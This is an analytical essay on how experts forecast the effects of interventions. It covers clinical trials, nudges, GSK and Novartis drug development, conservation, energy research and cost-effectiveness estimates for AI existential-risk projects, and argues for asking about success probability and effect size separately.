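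These investigators gave a probability but no effect size, so their answers can't be used to check whether they were optimistic about m1. The answers do show that investigators allow for failure when asked about it, though not enough, whereas a planned effect includes no such allowance. The data also have weaknesses: only 16.7% of the investigators contacted replied, they weren't paid for accuracy, and some may have wanted to sound confident about their own work. It is unclear whether outsiders would have done better, since the paper cites a study of neurology trials in which co-investigators were no more optimistic about the treatment than independent experts.

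### Nudges and other social policies

A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented, such as a reminder or a simpler form, without changing people's options or financial incentives. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) gathered 126 trials by two American "nudge units", teams that test such changes for government agencies. The trials covered 243 nudges and more than 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who took the desired action by 1.4 percentage points, from about 17%.

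Before seeing this result, 237 academics, students, officials and others forecast it. Their median forecast was 4 points and their average was 5.8, about four times the true figure. The median was 5 points among researchers who had never run a field experiment, 3.5 among those who had run at least five, and 1.95 among people who worked in nudge units.

Nudge-unit staff were not better forecasters in general. The same survey asked about nudges published in academic journals, which had an average effect of 8.7 points. The median forecast was 6 points for the whole group and 3.3 for the staff. DellaVigna and Linos suggest that each group relied too heavily on the results it saw most often.

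Much of the difference between the two sets of trials comes from selective publication. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that a trial with no significant result is about a tenth as likely to reach a journal as one with a significant result, though the estimate is imprecise. At that rate, if half of all trials succeeded, about 91% of the published ones would be successes. Someone who took p from journals would be far too optimistic, even without wishful thinking. The published successes would also exaggerate m1, for the reason given above. In the version of their paper published in 2022, they attribute about 70% of the difference in effects to selective publication and most of the rest to the kinds of nudge tested.

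Because the forecasters gave one number for the average nudge, nobody can divide their error between p and m1. Their median forecast was 2.6 points too high, while a forecast of no effect would have been off by only 1.4. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) makes this kind of comparison systematically. In one of its studies, 24 professors and graduate students, most of them at leading business schools, predicted how much various text messages would raise vaccination rates. One of the simple models predicted that none of the messages would have any effect. Such a model can be accurate, but it can't help anyone choose between messages because it gives them all the same score.

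A wider set of forecasts comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers invite predictions of their results. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed the platform's first 100 projects, which drew 53,298 forecasts. Results were available for 66 of the projects. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast for a project was a good predictor of which effects would be larger. Academics were more accurate than other people, though expertise in the particular field did not help. People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate, which is a reason for facilitators not to give extra weight to the most confident member of a panel.

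One study comes close to testing whether a question about an earlier stage makes people more cautious about the effect. *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* asked 280 experts about a project in Pakistan that used information technology to make politicians more responsive. The experts forecast compliance (how far people would take part as intended) and the average effect on everyone assigned to the project. The researchers randomly varied which question came first, and the order did not affect the experts' forecasts. If thinking about compliance had reminded experts that the project might fail, those who answered that question first should have forecast smaller effects.

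The experts also hardly responded to evidence. Some of them learned that a pilot had found no effect, and according to the study's abstract, people who called themselves experts in the area were especially resistant to this result. The overestimate comes from a single trial, so on its own it is weak evidence about experts in general. The result on question order is more useful, but it concerns only the direct answer. The researchers did not replace that answer with the product of two others, as two-stage elicitation would.

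Language models now forecast social experiments well. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave several models the plans of economics experiments and compared their forecasts with results that came out after the models' training data ended. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome, against 0.082 for a rule that predicts the average effect in the other papers. By squared error, it was almost twice as accurate as a forecast of zero.

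The model's forecasts needed little correction for optimism. When two of them differed by 1 point, the results differed by about 0.86 points on average. The models' ranges were also about as wide as they should have been, which is rare among human experts. Vivalt compares the models with simple rules rather than with people answering the same questions. The forecasts are also of overall effects, so they do not show whether a model can separate p from m1. A panel could still use such a forecast to check its own product.

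### Road and patient safety

Evidence on physical safety is much thinner. American road engineers use accident modification factors to express how a change to a road is expected to affect the number of crashes. A factor of 0.9 means 10% fewer crashes. National Academies material lists expert panels as the source of several factors, including those for street lighting, on-street parking and the slope of the roadside. Panel members ranked the variables to discuss by how large they thought each effect was and by how much reliable research existed. This procedure draws on evidence but does not test the experts' figures against later crashes.

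*Bowtie Analysis without Expert Acquisition for Safety Effect Assessments* (2023) avoids the problem by not asking experts. A bowtie diagram puts the crash in the middle, with its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. According to the study, expert estimates about new vehicle technology may be biased and imprecise, so it runs the analysis for every opinion an expert might plausibly hold. In its four crash cases, a preventive measure made a noticeable difference only if it reduced a specific risk factor to "very improbable" or lower.

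If nobody trusts the estimate of p, the probability that a measure works, an analyst using two-stage elicitation can calculate how high p would have to be to justify the cost. If a measure would cut accidents by 20% when it works and do nothing otherwise, and a town needs an expected cut of at least 5% to justify the cost, p has to be at least 25%. Experts may find it easier to say whether p is above or below 25% than to give an exact figure.

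The World Health Organization's forecast for surgical checklists and the results from Ontario cover different places and hospitals. This one comparison cannot show how optimistic patient-safety experts usually are, or whether they misjudge the checklist's use or its effect.

### Correcting forecasts from past results

An organisation that keeps records of its forecasts can correct new ones without asking any extra questions. Reference class forecasting does this by comparing the results of similar completed projects with their forecasts and adjusting the new forecast accordingly. Using Flyvbjerg's 66% average for rail benefits, a planner who expects a new line to carry 100,000 passengers a day would reduce the forecast to 66,000. HM Treasury's adjustment for optimism applies the same principle.

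If the organisation only wants the expected effect, a single multiplier may be enough. It corrects for failures, exaggerated successes and deliberate inflation together, so nobody has to know how much each contributed.

However, the multiplier has to match both the forecaster and the question. The average forecast for the nudge units was 5.8 points and the true figure was 1.4, so a correction for that group would multiply forecasts by about 0.24. Applied to the 1.95 points that nudge-unit staff predicted, it would give less than 0.5, far below the true 1.4. In the cancer example, the average effect was 0.38 times the planned one. If an expert predicts a 30% reduction if a drug works and a 40% chance that it works, the expected reduction is already 12%. Multiplying that by 0.38 would discount for failure twice.

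Shrinking each forecast towards a typical value, as Smith and Winkler do, is a gentler correction than replacing it with a fixed estimate for the whole class, because it keeps some of the expert's knowledge about the particular measure. The Social Science Prediction Platform recommends this correction, and also suggests averaging several forecasts and giving more weight to people who have been accurate before.

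None of these corrections separates the probability that an intervention succeeds from the size of its effect if it does. An organisation that needs to know both, like the town with a target to meet, still has to ask about each separately. Past results can supply starting values for the answers.

Choosing the class is harder than it sounds, as the success rates in the trials discussed above show:

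| Trials | What counted as success | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer drugs, from Gan and colleagues | A result that was not negative | 37.5% |
| American cancer network, 2007–2017 | Significant benefit | 21.5% |
| Mostly non-cancer trials in the investigator survey | Significant benefit | 43.3% |
| Cochrane Database, from van Zwet and colleagues | Significant result, in either direction | 29% |

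A panel on a new cancer drug could defend a starting p of either 21.5% or 37.5%, and that choice might matter more than anything its experts say afterwards. The investigators could rank their trials modestly well, which is a reason to let experts move p away from the base rate, but not very far without good evidence.

After the correction for luck, the American cancer trials give starting values of 21.5% for p, 20% for m1 and 9% for m0, which produce the average of 11.4%. If the panel has good reasons to raise p to 40%, the expected reduction becomes 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 9%, or 13.4%. Almost doubling the chance of success adds only two percentage points because so many "failed" trials involved treatments with some benefit. Defining success as a true reduction of at least 15% would make p matter more to patients, but trial records rarely contain a base rate for that.

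## Use in drug development, conservation and energy research

GSK planned its largest trials to have 90% power, but across the industry such trials succeeded much less than 90% of the time. Stylianou, Blanks and colleagues (2022) say in *Quantitative decision making for investment in global health intervention trials* that GSK stopped treating power as a chance of success because of this gap.

In the talk *Using prior elicitation and Bayesian thinking to help shape decision making*, GSK statistician Best (2015) illustrates the gap with a cancer drug. Phase 2 trials look for the first good evidence of benefit, and regulators rely on the large phase 3 trials. The drug's phase 2 trial gave a hazard ratio of 0.75, with a margin of error from 0.46 to 1.23. The phase 3 trial had 90% power to detect a ratio of 0.78, but its result was 1.02, which means no benefit. Best calculated in retrospect that,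 based on the phase 2 data alone, the phase 3 trial had a 68% chance of success.

Even the 68% estimate does not specifically allow for a drug that does nothing. Suppose the planners had started with a 60% chance of no effect and a 40% chance of a hazard ratio of 0.78. The phase 2 result is about 1.9 times as likely with a hazard ratio of 0.78 as with no effect, so it would have raised the probability that the drug works from 40% to about 56%. The chance of success in phase 3 would then have been 0.56 × 90% + 0.44 × 2.5%, or just over 51%. This is closer to what happened, but any example in which the drug failed will favour the more pessimistic method.

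### GSK's record

GSK introduced formal elicitation in 2014 and ran more than 30 sessions in 2015 and 2016, mostly for phase 2 and later trials. Since 2017 its project teams have routinely calculated assurance before asking the company's boards for money. A session takes about half a day, plus an hour of training for each expert.

The company's best-known case involved a two-drug combination for rhinitis, an inflammation of the nose. The combination had done well in a phase 2 trial in which researchers exposed patients to measured amounts of allergen, but nobody knew how well that result would carry over to everyday life, where the phase 3 trials would take place. Six experts agreed on a prior for the difference between the combination and one of its two components. Meanwhile, statisticians used trials of similar drugs to build a model that predicted the phase 3 effect from the phase 2 effect.

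The experts' prior gave an assurance of about 55%, and the model gave about 80%. The model allowed for the combination being worse than the single drug, which the experts thought scientifically implausible, and for very large benefits, which they thought almost as unlikely. After seeing the lower figure, the team preferred to stagger the two phase 3 trials instead of running them at the same time.

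Dallow and colleagues call the model's figure over-optimistic but do not report how the trials turned out. The case also compares experts with a model, so it does not test two-stage elicitation. The experts gave a single distribution for the overall effect, and nobody asked them separately whether the combination would work.

Best's talk describes a case where GSK did ask both questions. The drug was for a rare disease in which earlier trials had failed, and the experts answered without seeing the results of the phase 2 trial then under way. They agreed on a 25% chance that the drug worked, with individual answers from 10% to 40%. If it did work, they expected it to slow patients' decline by about 30%, so the expected effect was 7.5%. The phase 2 trial was negative, and GSK dropped its plans for phase 3. The statisticians later used the experts' answers to calculate the assurance of the phase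 2 trial, which was 21%.

The slides present the two questions as a way of managing "over-optimism", and this case fits that description. But showing that the split reduced over-optimism would have required a second panel to give a direct estimate for the same drug. Given the disease's history of failures, that panel might have been just as cautious.

Keeping p separate also lets a company see how its risk changes as evidence arrives. Best, in *Use of Informative Priors in Model-Informed Drug Development*, a later tutorial that counts more than 60 GSK sessions, describes a drug that acts on the body in a new way. The biology looked promising, but most drugs for the disease had failed, so the experts put a 50% chance on no effect. The statisticians then calculated in advance what they would believe if the drug passed each planned check:

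| Stage | Chance the drug does nothing | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Start of phase 2 | 50% | 17% |
| Passes a check after 50 patients | 15% | 37% |
| Passes a check after 100 patients | 4% | 53% |
| Start of phase 3 | Below 1% | 59% |

By the start of phase 3, almost none of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the drug has no effect. The other 41% comes from the chance that the effect is too small or the trial is unlucky. A board looking only at the last column could not tell that more evidence on whether the drug works would then be of little use, while evidence on the size of its effect could still change the decision. *Practical experiences of adopting assurance as a quantitative framework*, by Crisp, Best and colleagues, also recommends breaking assurance into conditional steps like these, because it helps a company see when each development option will reduce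 its risk.

Sometimes the main source of doubt is something other than p or m1. One example is the tutorial's rare-disease trial, where two doctors disagreed about how investigators would choose patients. With a sample size of 40, the chance of success was 78% if one doctor was right about the placebo group and 43% on the pooled view of the other experts. Raising the sample size to 60 increased these figures to 89% and 57%, so the chance of success depended more on which view was right than on the larger sample.

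GSK reports that, by the end of 2015, elicitation had led it to cut the size of one phase 3 trial by 25%, which saved more than £15 million and eight months, and to add early futility checks to several others. These are real benefits if the smaller trial was still large enough. They do not depend on the experts' probabilities being accurate, because an overconfident panel could also have persuaded the company to run a smaller trial.

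### A trial for newborns in Kenya

Stylianou and colleagues applied GSK's method outside commercial drug development. The skin of very premature babies is a poor barrier against infection, and several studies suggested that treating it with sunflower seed oil might save lives. Most of the evidence came from South Asia. GSK, the charity Save the Children and several research institutes wanted to know whether a trial in Kenya was worth running.

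Nine experts estimated the probability that the treatment would have "any measurable benefit" on newborn deaths beyond standard care. The panel's answer was 66% for babies of up to 1,500 grams and 48% for babies of up to 2,000 grams. The experts then assumed some benefit and gave a range that they were 99% sure contained the true reduction in deaths. Together, their answers ran from 1% to 50%. The panel could not meet, so each expert justified their answers in writing.

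The analysts treated every reduction from 1% to 50% as equally likely. A positive trial needed a statistically significant reduction of at least 15%. Since 35 of the 49 percentage points in the range lie above 15%, the chance of such a reduction is 71% if the treatment works. Multiplying this by 0.66, the probability that the treatment works, gives an overall chance of 47%. A million simulated trials for the smaller babies gave the same figure.

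The flat distribution is a weak point because someone who would be very surprised by a reduction of more than 50% probably does not think 45% is as likely as 15%. If the most likely reduction were 10%, with larger ones becoming steadily less likely up to 50%, the average effect would fall from about 25% to 20%, and the chance of a positive trial would fall from 47% to about 41%. The panel was careful about p, but nobody asked which effects within the range were more likely.

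Five of the nine experts had also helped design the proposed trial, and Stylianou and colleagues acknowledge the possible conflict of interest. They conclude that the trial was likely to give a clear answer, since it had only an 8% chance of showing a reduction between 10% and 15%. That range is narrow, and the chance of a plainly negative result was 45%. The pandemic then delayed the trial beyond the end of the partnership that would have run it, so there is no result to compare with the forecast.

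### Where the success probability comes from

In Kenya the panel supplied p itself. Drug companies have also tried taking it wholly or partly from past results.

The simplest approach is to fix p at an industry rate. In *Advantages of a wholly Bayesian approach to assessing efficacy*, Walley and colleagues (2015) put a 60% probability on no effect in their case study of a Pfizer drug for chronic kidney disease. Using an industry rate keeps the panel's optimism out of p, but the analyst still has to choose the rate, and the available rates differ widely. In *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, a white paper from the data company Citeline, Chancellor (2024) analysed 10,954 development programmes from 2014 to 2023. The success rate was 28% in phase 2 and 55% in phase 3. A drug entering phase 1 had a 6.7% chance of reaching the market overall, with rates ranging from 4.5% for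 respiratory diseases to 19.1% for blood diseases.

Another widely used study, *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, by Wong, Siah and Lo, estimated the phase 2 success rate at 58.3%, while earlier studies had found rates between 30.7% and 32.4%. If the effect is 20% given success and zero given failure, raising the probability of success from 28% to 58.3% would raise the expected effect from 5.6% to 11.7%.

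Citeline counts a programme as successful when it moves to the next phase. But companies also abandon effective drugs that would not sell, and Chancellor names lack of market potential as a leading cause of abandonment. The share of drugs with some benefit could therefore be well above 28%.

GSK shows its experts such rates only as background, so how much their optimism raises p depends on how hard the facilitator presses them to justify a higher figure. Dallow and colleagues also describe a method by Sabin and colleagues that produces a sceptical, an optimistic and an uninformative prior, each with its own assurance. They object that a board, which can make only one decision, would have to choose which prior to believe.

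Novartis gets p from past success rates by calculation. Hampson, Bornkamp and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the assessment of the probability of success*, start with the target effect, the smallest effect that the company believes would get the drug used and paid for. They then combine two bell curves for the true average effect:

prior = ω × null curve + (1 − ω) × target curve

The null curve is centred on zero and gives a 1% chance that the effect reaches the target. The target curve is centred on the target and gives a 1% chance that there is no benefit. The weight on the null curve is ω, so 1 − ω roughly corresponds to p.

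To find ω, the statisticians imagine a standard development programme, with one phase 2 trial and one or two phase 3 trials. They calculate how often it would succeed if the effect came from the null curve (A) and if it came from the target curve (B). They then choose the ω that makes the overall success rate equal to the historical rate for similar drugs (r):

ω = (r − B) ÷ (A − B)

Suppose such programmes succeed 2% of the time under the null curve and 50% of the time under the target curve, and the historical rate is 38%. Then ω = (0.38 − 0.50) ÷ (0.02 − 0.50) = 0.25, which leaves 75% of the weight on the target curve. This weight is about twice the historical success rate because good drugs often fail trials. An analyst who set p to 38% would count those failures twice, once in p and again in the simulated trial.

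In a real case involving a Novartis heart drug, the industry rates for the relevant stages were 72%, 72% and 76%, which multiply to 39%. The calculation put 77% of the weight on the target curve. The probability that the drug had any benefit was higher, about 88%, because half of the null curve also lies on the side of benefit.

The historical rate limits the weight on success but not the size of the effect. The formula assumes that standard trials are big enough to detect the target, whatever it is, so with a single outcome, ω is the same for a target of 10% or 20%. Doubling the target therefore doubles the average effect in the prior. Phase 2 data can correct this later, and a higher target is harder to meet, so a team gains little by exaggerating the target when the company asks only about the chance of success. But someone who used the prior to estimate the expected benefit before any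 trial would be treating the company's goal as a forecast of m1.

Once phase 2 results arrive, the prior also guards against overestimating the effect because of a lucky result. Researchers at Pfizer had suggested reducing every phase 2 estimate by 10%. The Novartis method reduces the estimate more when the trial was small or its result was weak.

The method needs a history of similar drugs. For very new treatments, such as some gene therapies, Hampson and colleagues accept that industry rates may be irrelevant and suggest asking experts directly about the effect.

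### Two Novartis programmes

The heart drug shows how many different risks can go into a single probability. Its early trial had measured a substance in the blood, while the phase 3 trial would count medical events such as deaths. Four experts estimated the effect on those events for each of three possible effects on the blood measure. The statisticians averaged their answers and simulated the trial:

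- The chance of a statistically significant result on the main outcome was 57%.
- Requiring a large enough effect, and a favourable trend in deaths from a specific cause, lowered it to 50%.
- Allowing for a serious safety problem lowered it to 48%.
- Allowing for rejection by regulators, or failure on other measures needed to sell the drug, lowered it to 38%.

For the last step, Novartis had surveyed 46 senior staff about programmes with various combinations of risks. The survey asked how many out of 100 such programmes would fail after a positive phase 3 trial, and it received 30 usable replies.

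Hampson and colleagues believe, from their experience piloting the framework, that it gives more accurate probabilities. They give no figures for accuracy and do not report how the heart drug's trial ended.

Novartis did publish the outcome of another pilot, a July 2019 workshop on the asthma drug fevipiprant, in *Eliciting judgements about dependent quantities of interest* (Holzhauer, Hampson and colleagues, 2021). Almost all the phase 3 trial data had been collected, but nobody at the workshop knew the results. A phase 2 trial had found that the drug reduced eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, in patients' sputum. Five company experts, two of them from the drug's own team, estimated how far a given reduction in these cells would reduce severe asthma attacks. For a 65% reduction in the cells, they expected about a third fewer attacks and gave a 30% chance that the drug would prevent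 more than 40% of them. They also estimated the drug's effect on lung function and how closely the two effects would be related.

The company's target was at least 40% fewer attacks and at least 120 millilitres more air breathed out in one second. The answers gave a 4% chance of reaching the market with those results. With a target of 30% fewer attacks and no requirement for lung function, the chance would have been 41%. Both figures use the same judgements about the drug, so the tenfold difference came entirely from the change in target.

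The trials nearly ruled out both targets, and Novartis did not apply to sell the drug for asthma. Holzhauer and colleagues report close agreement between the experts and the trials, but caution against reading too much into one example. The agreement was better for lung function, where the experts had almost ruled out the target, than for asthma attacks, where they had thought it a reasonable possibility.

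One failure is also weak evidence about whether 4% was the right number. A programme with a 4% chance of success fails 96% of the time, and one with a 40% chance fails 60% of the time, so the result favours 4% over 40% by a factor of only 1.6. The workshop took place four years after Novartis decided to start phase 3, and the experts had evidence that was not available then. They divided the problem by how much the drug reduced eosinophils, without answering a separate question about whether it worked, and agreed that any plausible reduction implied at least some benefit.

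### Scoring a company's forecasts

A fair test would compare many of a company's probabilities with the results. Dallow and colleagues say GSK would need to do this across many completed studies before anyone could judge its experts. Neither they nor the Novartis researchers provide such a comparison. The best evidence on calibration in drug trials therefore still comes from *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, which surveyed investigators who worked without these protocols.

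Thirty sessions would have been too few anyway, because a company whose forecasts were 16 percentage points too high on average, as the investigators' were, could easily miss the bias. If about half of 30 trials succeeded, the success rate would have a margin of error of about 18 points either way. With 100 trials the margin would be about 10 points.

The results would also be a biased sample, because companies rarely test drugs that their experts consider hopeless. Forecasts of 5% could almost never be checked against a result, and the optimizer's curse would make even an unbiased panel look optimistic about the drugs that went ahead. Elicitation can also change the outcome it is meant to predict. GSK reworded the entry criteria of its rare-disease trial after the elicitation, so the original 43% estimate no longer applied.

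A company could still learn a good deal by recording p, m1 and the exact success condition before each trial, and by recording them for the trials it decides not to run. For a few drugs, it could also ask a second panel for a direct estimate. The selection of promising drugs would then affect both methods equally.

### Conservation projects

Conservation agencies have many more species in danger than they can pay to protect, so they have to rank projects. Joseph, Maloney and Possingham (2009) proposed the Project Prioritization Protocol for this purpose and applied it to threatened species in New Zealand. The benefit of a project is the increase in a species' chance of survival if the project succeeds. The protocol multiplies this by the probability of success and by a weight for how much people value the species, then divides by the cost:

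priority = weight × benefit × p ÷ cost

Apart from the weight and the cost, this is the two-stage formula with m0 set to zero. Take three invented projects for species of equal value, with a budget of $1.5 million:

| Project | Benefit if successful | p | Cost | Score without p | Score with p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove predators from an island | 60 points | 30% | $1 million | 60 | 18 |
| Restore a wetland | 40 points | 90% | $1 million | 40 | 36 |
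| Fence a nesting site | 25 points | 80% | $0.5 million | 50 | 40 |

Benefits are in percentage points of survival, and scores are in points per million dollars. Without p, the agency would fund the island and the fence, for an expected gain of 18 + 20 = 38 points. With p, it would fund the fence and the wetland, for an expected gain of 20 + 36 = 56 points at the same cost.

If all three probabilities were too high by the same factor, the order would stay the same. But if the island's supporters claimed a 70% chance instead of 30%, the island's score would rise to 42 and it would return to first place. An agency that lets each project's own team estimate p therefore rewards the most optimistic team.

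Experts can also misread questions about benefit, because the benefit is itself a change in probability. A careful biologist asked how much the island project would improve a bird's chance of survival might already allow for failure and answer 18 points. Multiplying that by the project's 30% chance of success would count failure twice and reduce the estimate to 5.4 points. The same mistake would reduce the wetland estimate only from 36 points to 32.4, so it penalises risky projects most.

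Priority Threat Management extends the approach from single species to whole regions. Experts estimate how much each strategy, such as controlling feral cats or managing fire, would improve the survival of many species. The analyst adds up these benefits, multiplies by the strategy's feasibility and divides by its cost. Feasibility combines the chance that people will carry out the strategy with the chance that it will then work. These are two of the meanings of success that caused confusion over surgical checklists. Asking about them separately is useful because a plan that landowners refuse to follow needs a different remedy from one that fails to control the cats.

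Many agencies use cruder formulas. Pannell and Gibson (2016) used data from past environmental projects to simulate what happens when an agency ranks projects with a faulty formula. The loss of environmental benefit was often large. Ignoring costs and adding scores that should be multiplied were among the most damaging mistakes. Suppose an agency scores benefit and probability out of 100 and takes the average. A project with a benefit of 100 and no chance of success scores 50, while one with a benefit of 40 and an even chance scores 45. Multiplying benefit by probability instead gives the first project 0 and the second 20.

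These simulations strongly support including p in the formula as a multiplier. They measure the loss from combining experts' estimates badly, but don't test whether the estimates are accurate. To find out whether its experts' probabilities were too high, an agency would have to wait years and then count the projects that had worked.

### Energy research

Governments that fund energy research face a similar choice, but the chance of success also depends on how much they spend. Baker and colleagues have studied technologies such as solar cells and carbon capture. They first set a technical target, such as a solar cell with a given efficiency and cost, and ask experts how likely the target is to be reached by a certain date with a given budget. Then they use an economic model to estimate what the technology would be worth if it existed, for example how much it would reduce the cost of cutting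 emissions.

The experts never estimate the benefit. An engineer who is too hopeful about a new cell can inflate p but has no influence over the model's figure for m1. Economists can model the benefit separately because the target describes the technology precisely enough. However, their model introduces errors about future prices and policies.

In an invented example, experts give a 20% chance of reaching the target if the government spends $10 million a year for ten years, and 35% if it spends $40 million a year. The economic model values the technology at $2 billion. The larger programme costs an extra $300 million and adds 15 percentage points to the chance of success, which is worth 0.15 × $2 billion, or $300 million. The two programmes are therefore equally good if we ignore the delay before the benefits arrive.

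The decision depends on the difference between the two probabilities. If the experts were 10 points too optimistic about both budgets, the comparison would not change, but if they were too optimistic only about the larger one, the government would waste money on it. For the same reason, the experts should also estimate how likely it is that someone will reach the target without government money. If that chance is 15%, the smaller programme adds only 5 points, and its expected benefit falls from $400 million to $100 million, which is what the programme costs.

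A fixed target also brings back the problem of near misses. A solar cell that misses its cost target by a tenth counts as a failure but might still be worth most of the $2 billion, in which case setting m0 to zero would undervalue the research. One solution is to ask the experts about several targets of increasing difficulty and have the economists value each. The experts' probabilities must fall as the targets get harder, so the facilitator can easily catch inconsistent answers.

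## Estimates for AI safety interventions

GSK's spike-and-smear prior assumes that a failed drug does no harm. That assumption doesn't hold for work on AI risk, because a technique that makes AI systems easier to control may also make them more useful, which could speed up the development of dangerous ones. An estimate therefore has to include the chance that the work backfires and how much damage that would do.

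### Allowing for harm

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable projects, released a software tool called the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model in 2023. It covers global health, animal welfare and existential risk (mainly human extinction). Users enter a range for each uncertain quantity, and the tool draws 150,000 sets of values from those ranges. For each set, it also selects at random whether the project works, does nothing or backfires. The results show how often the money achieves nothing. Reducing every result by the chance of failure would give the same average but would not show this frequency.

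One user's published account of the tool gives its placeholder values for a large project on AI misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend). The project has a 97.3% chance of no effect. If it has an effect, there is a 70% chance that the effect is good and a 30% chance that it is harmful, and the harm is 30% as large as the benefit would have been. If the benefit is x, the sum is:

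| Outcome | Probability | Effect | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project helps | 2.7% × 70% = 1.89% | x | 0.0189x |
| Nothing changes | 97.3% | 0 | 0 |
| The project backfires | 2.7% × 30% = 0.81% | −0.3x | −0.0024x |

The expected effect is about 0.016x. An expert who gave x as the expected effect would overstate it by a factor of about 60, compared with 2.3 for the trials in the investigator survey. Asking for effect size and success probability separately therefore matters far more for interventions that are unlikely to succeed, provided the expert can distinguish a 3% chance from a 30% one.

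With these values, the risk of harm reduces the expected benefit by about an eighth. If the harm were as large as the benefit, the reduction would be 43%, and if the harm were more than 2.3 times as large, the project would do more harm than good on average.

The two-stage formula can account for harm through m0. Here m0 is about −0.0025x, an average over many cases where nothing happens and a few where the project backfires. Few experts could estimate that number directly. It is easier to ask them for the chance of any effect, then the chance that the effect is good, and then the size of each kind of effect.

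Simulating such a project is harder than multiplying the estimates. Of 150,000 draws, the project would have any effect in only about 4,050, and the effect would be harmful in 1,215 of those. In most of the 4,050, humanity would survive or die out regardless of the project. In the rest, the project's value depends on how long humanity lasts and how fast it spreads through space. Rethink Priorities found that when users allowed for a very long future, the average value swung between positive and negative from one run to the next, and stabilized only after billions of draws.

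The model also draws each quantity independently. Rethink Priorities warns that the expected value could become massively negative if projects were more likely to backfire in the futures where humanity would otherwise have spread fastest. This correlation could exist without changing any of the individual answers, so an interviewer who asked only about each quantity separately would miss it.

### Twelve versions of one project

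Laura Duffy, also of Rethink Priorities, used similar inputs to compare twelve scenarios for a $100 million project to reduce existential risk. Duffy counted only people living in the next 120 to 180 years, to see whether such work could compete with other charities without assumptions about the distant future. The table shows six of the scenarios, with benefits in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of risk removed per billion dollars.

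| Scenario | Chance of any effect | Chance it is good | Benefit if good | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.5 to 5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.5 to 5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 0.5 to 5 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 90% | 90% | 5 to 15 | 7.2 |
| 9 | 20% | 55% | 50 to 150 | 6.9 |
| 11 | 90% | 90% | 500 to 1,000 | 567 |

If the project backfires, the harm ranges from 10% of the benefit to 60% in some scenarios and 100% in others. Scenarios 3 and 4 differ only in the chance that an effect is good, and raising that chance from 55% to 90% doubles the expected benefit.

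Scenarios 7 and 9 have almost the same expected benefit, although the project has an 81% chance of helping in scenario 7 and only 11% in scenario 9. Both have a 9% chance of doing harm, but the harm is much larger in scenario 9 because it is set as a share of the benefit of success, which is larger there. Someone who cares only about the average would be nearly indifferent between the two. Duffy found that even a slight aversion to wasting money or doing damage made projects like scenario 9 worse than doing nothing, while projects like scenario 7 remained better than doing nothing under small to moderate aversion.

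Across the twelve scenarios, the chance of helping varies by a factor of about seven, and the size of the benefit varies by a factor of several hundred. Duffy considers the three scenarios with the largest expected benefits implausible, but even without them the benefit varies more than the chance does. Asking separately about the chance of success would therefore not resolve the larger disagreement, which is over the size of the benefit if the intervention helps.

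These differences can decide where money goes. Duffy estimates that a project must remove about 1.5 basis points per billion dollars to be ten times as cost-effective as donating to a charity that distributes malaria nets. Scenario 4 narrowly meets that threshold and scenario 3 does not, and no record of past projects shows which scenario is more realistic.

Rethink Priorities acknowledges this weakness in its description of the model, warning that a probability distribution can give false confidence when people have merely replaced their ignorance with "a somewhat arbitrary distribution". The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and questions whether anyone can justify the specific probabilities of extinction quoted in policy debates. It argues that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that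 reasonable people can reject, but accepts that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers.

The problem is worse for a project's effect than for the risk itself. If the true chance of any effect is 0.3% instead of 2.7%, the expected effect falls from 0.016x to 0.002x. Yet even among 100 similar projects, only about three would have an effect at 2.7%, and probably none would at 0.3%. Nobody could count them anyway, because a small change in the risk of extinction cannot be observed.

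A funder who doesn't trust the estimated chance of success can still calculate the chance at which a project breaks even, as with a road measure. With the placeholder values for harm, the expected effect is 0.61x multiplied by the chance that the project has any effect. If the project costs 1% of the value of x, it breaks even when that chance is 1.6%. The placeholder of 2.7% is above this threshold, but not by enough to reassure anyone who thinks it is a guess.

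### Catastrophe with and without mitigations

Other researchers have asked experts how likely a catastrophe is with and without protective measures. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

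The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, and experts rated only those they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

Each expert did this twice. In the "business as usual" scenario, governments and organisations add no new measures specific to AI. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. The experts' average probabilities of catastrophe for four of the risks were:

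| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five were still above 10% and all 24 were at or above 5%.

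These answers estimate the effect of mitigations if people adopt them, because the second scenario assumes adoption. The survey had no question about how likely adoption was. If the chance were 30%, the expected reduction for dangerous capabilities would be 0.3 × 9.5, or about 3 percentage points, and the overall chance of catastrophe would be nearly 19%. Quoting the 12% as a forecast would assume that governments and companies will adopt the mitigations.

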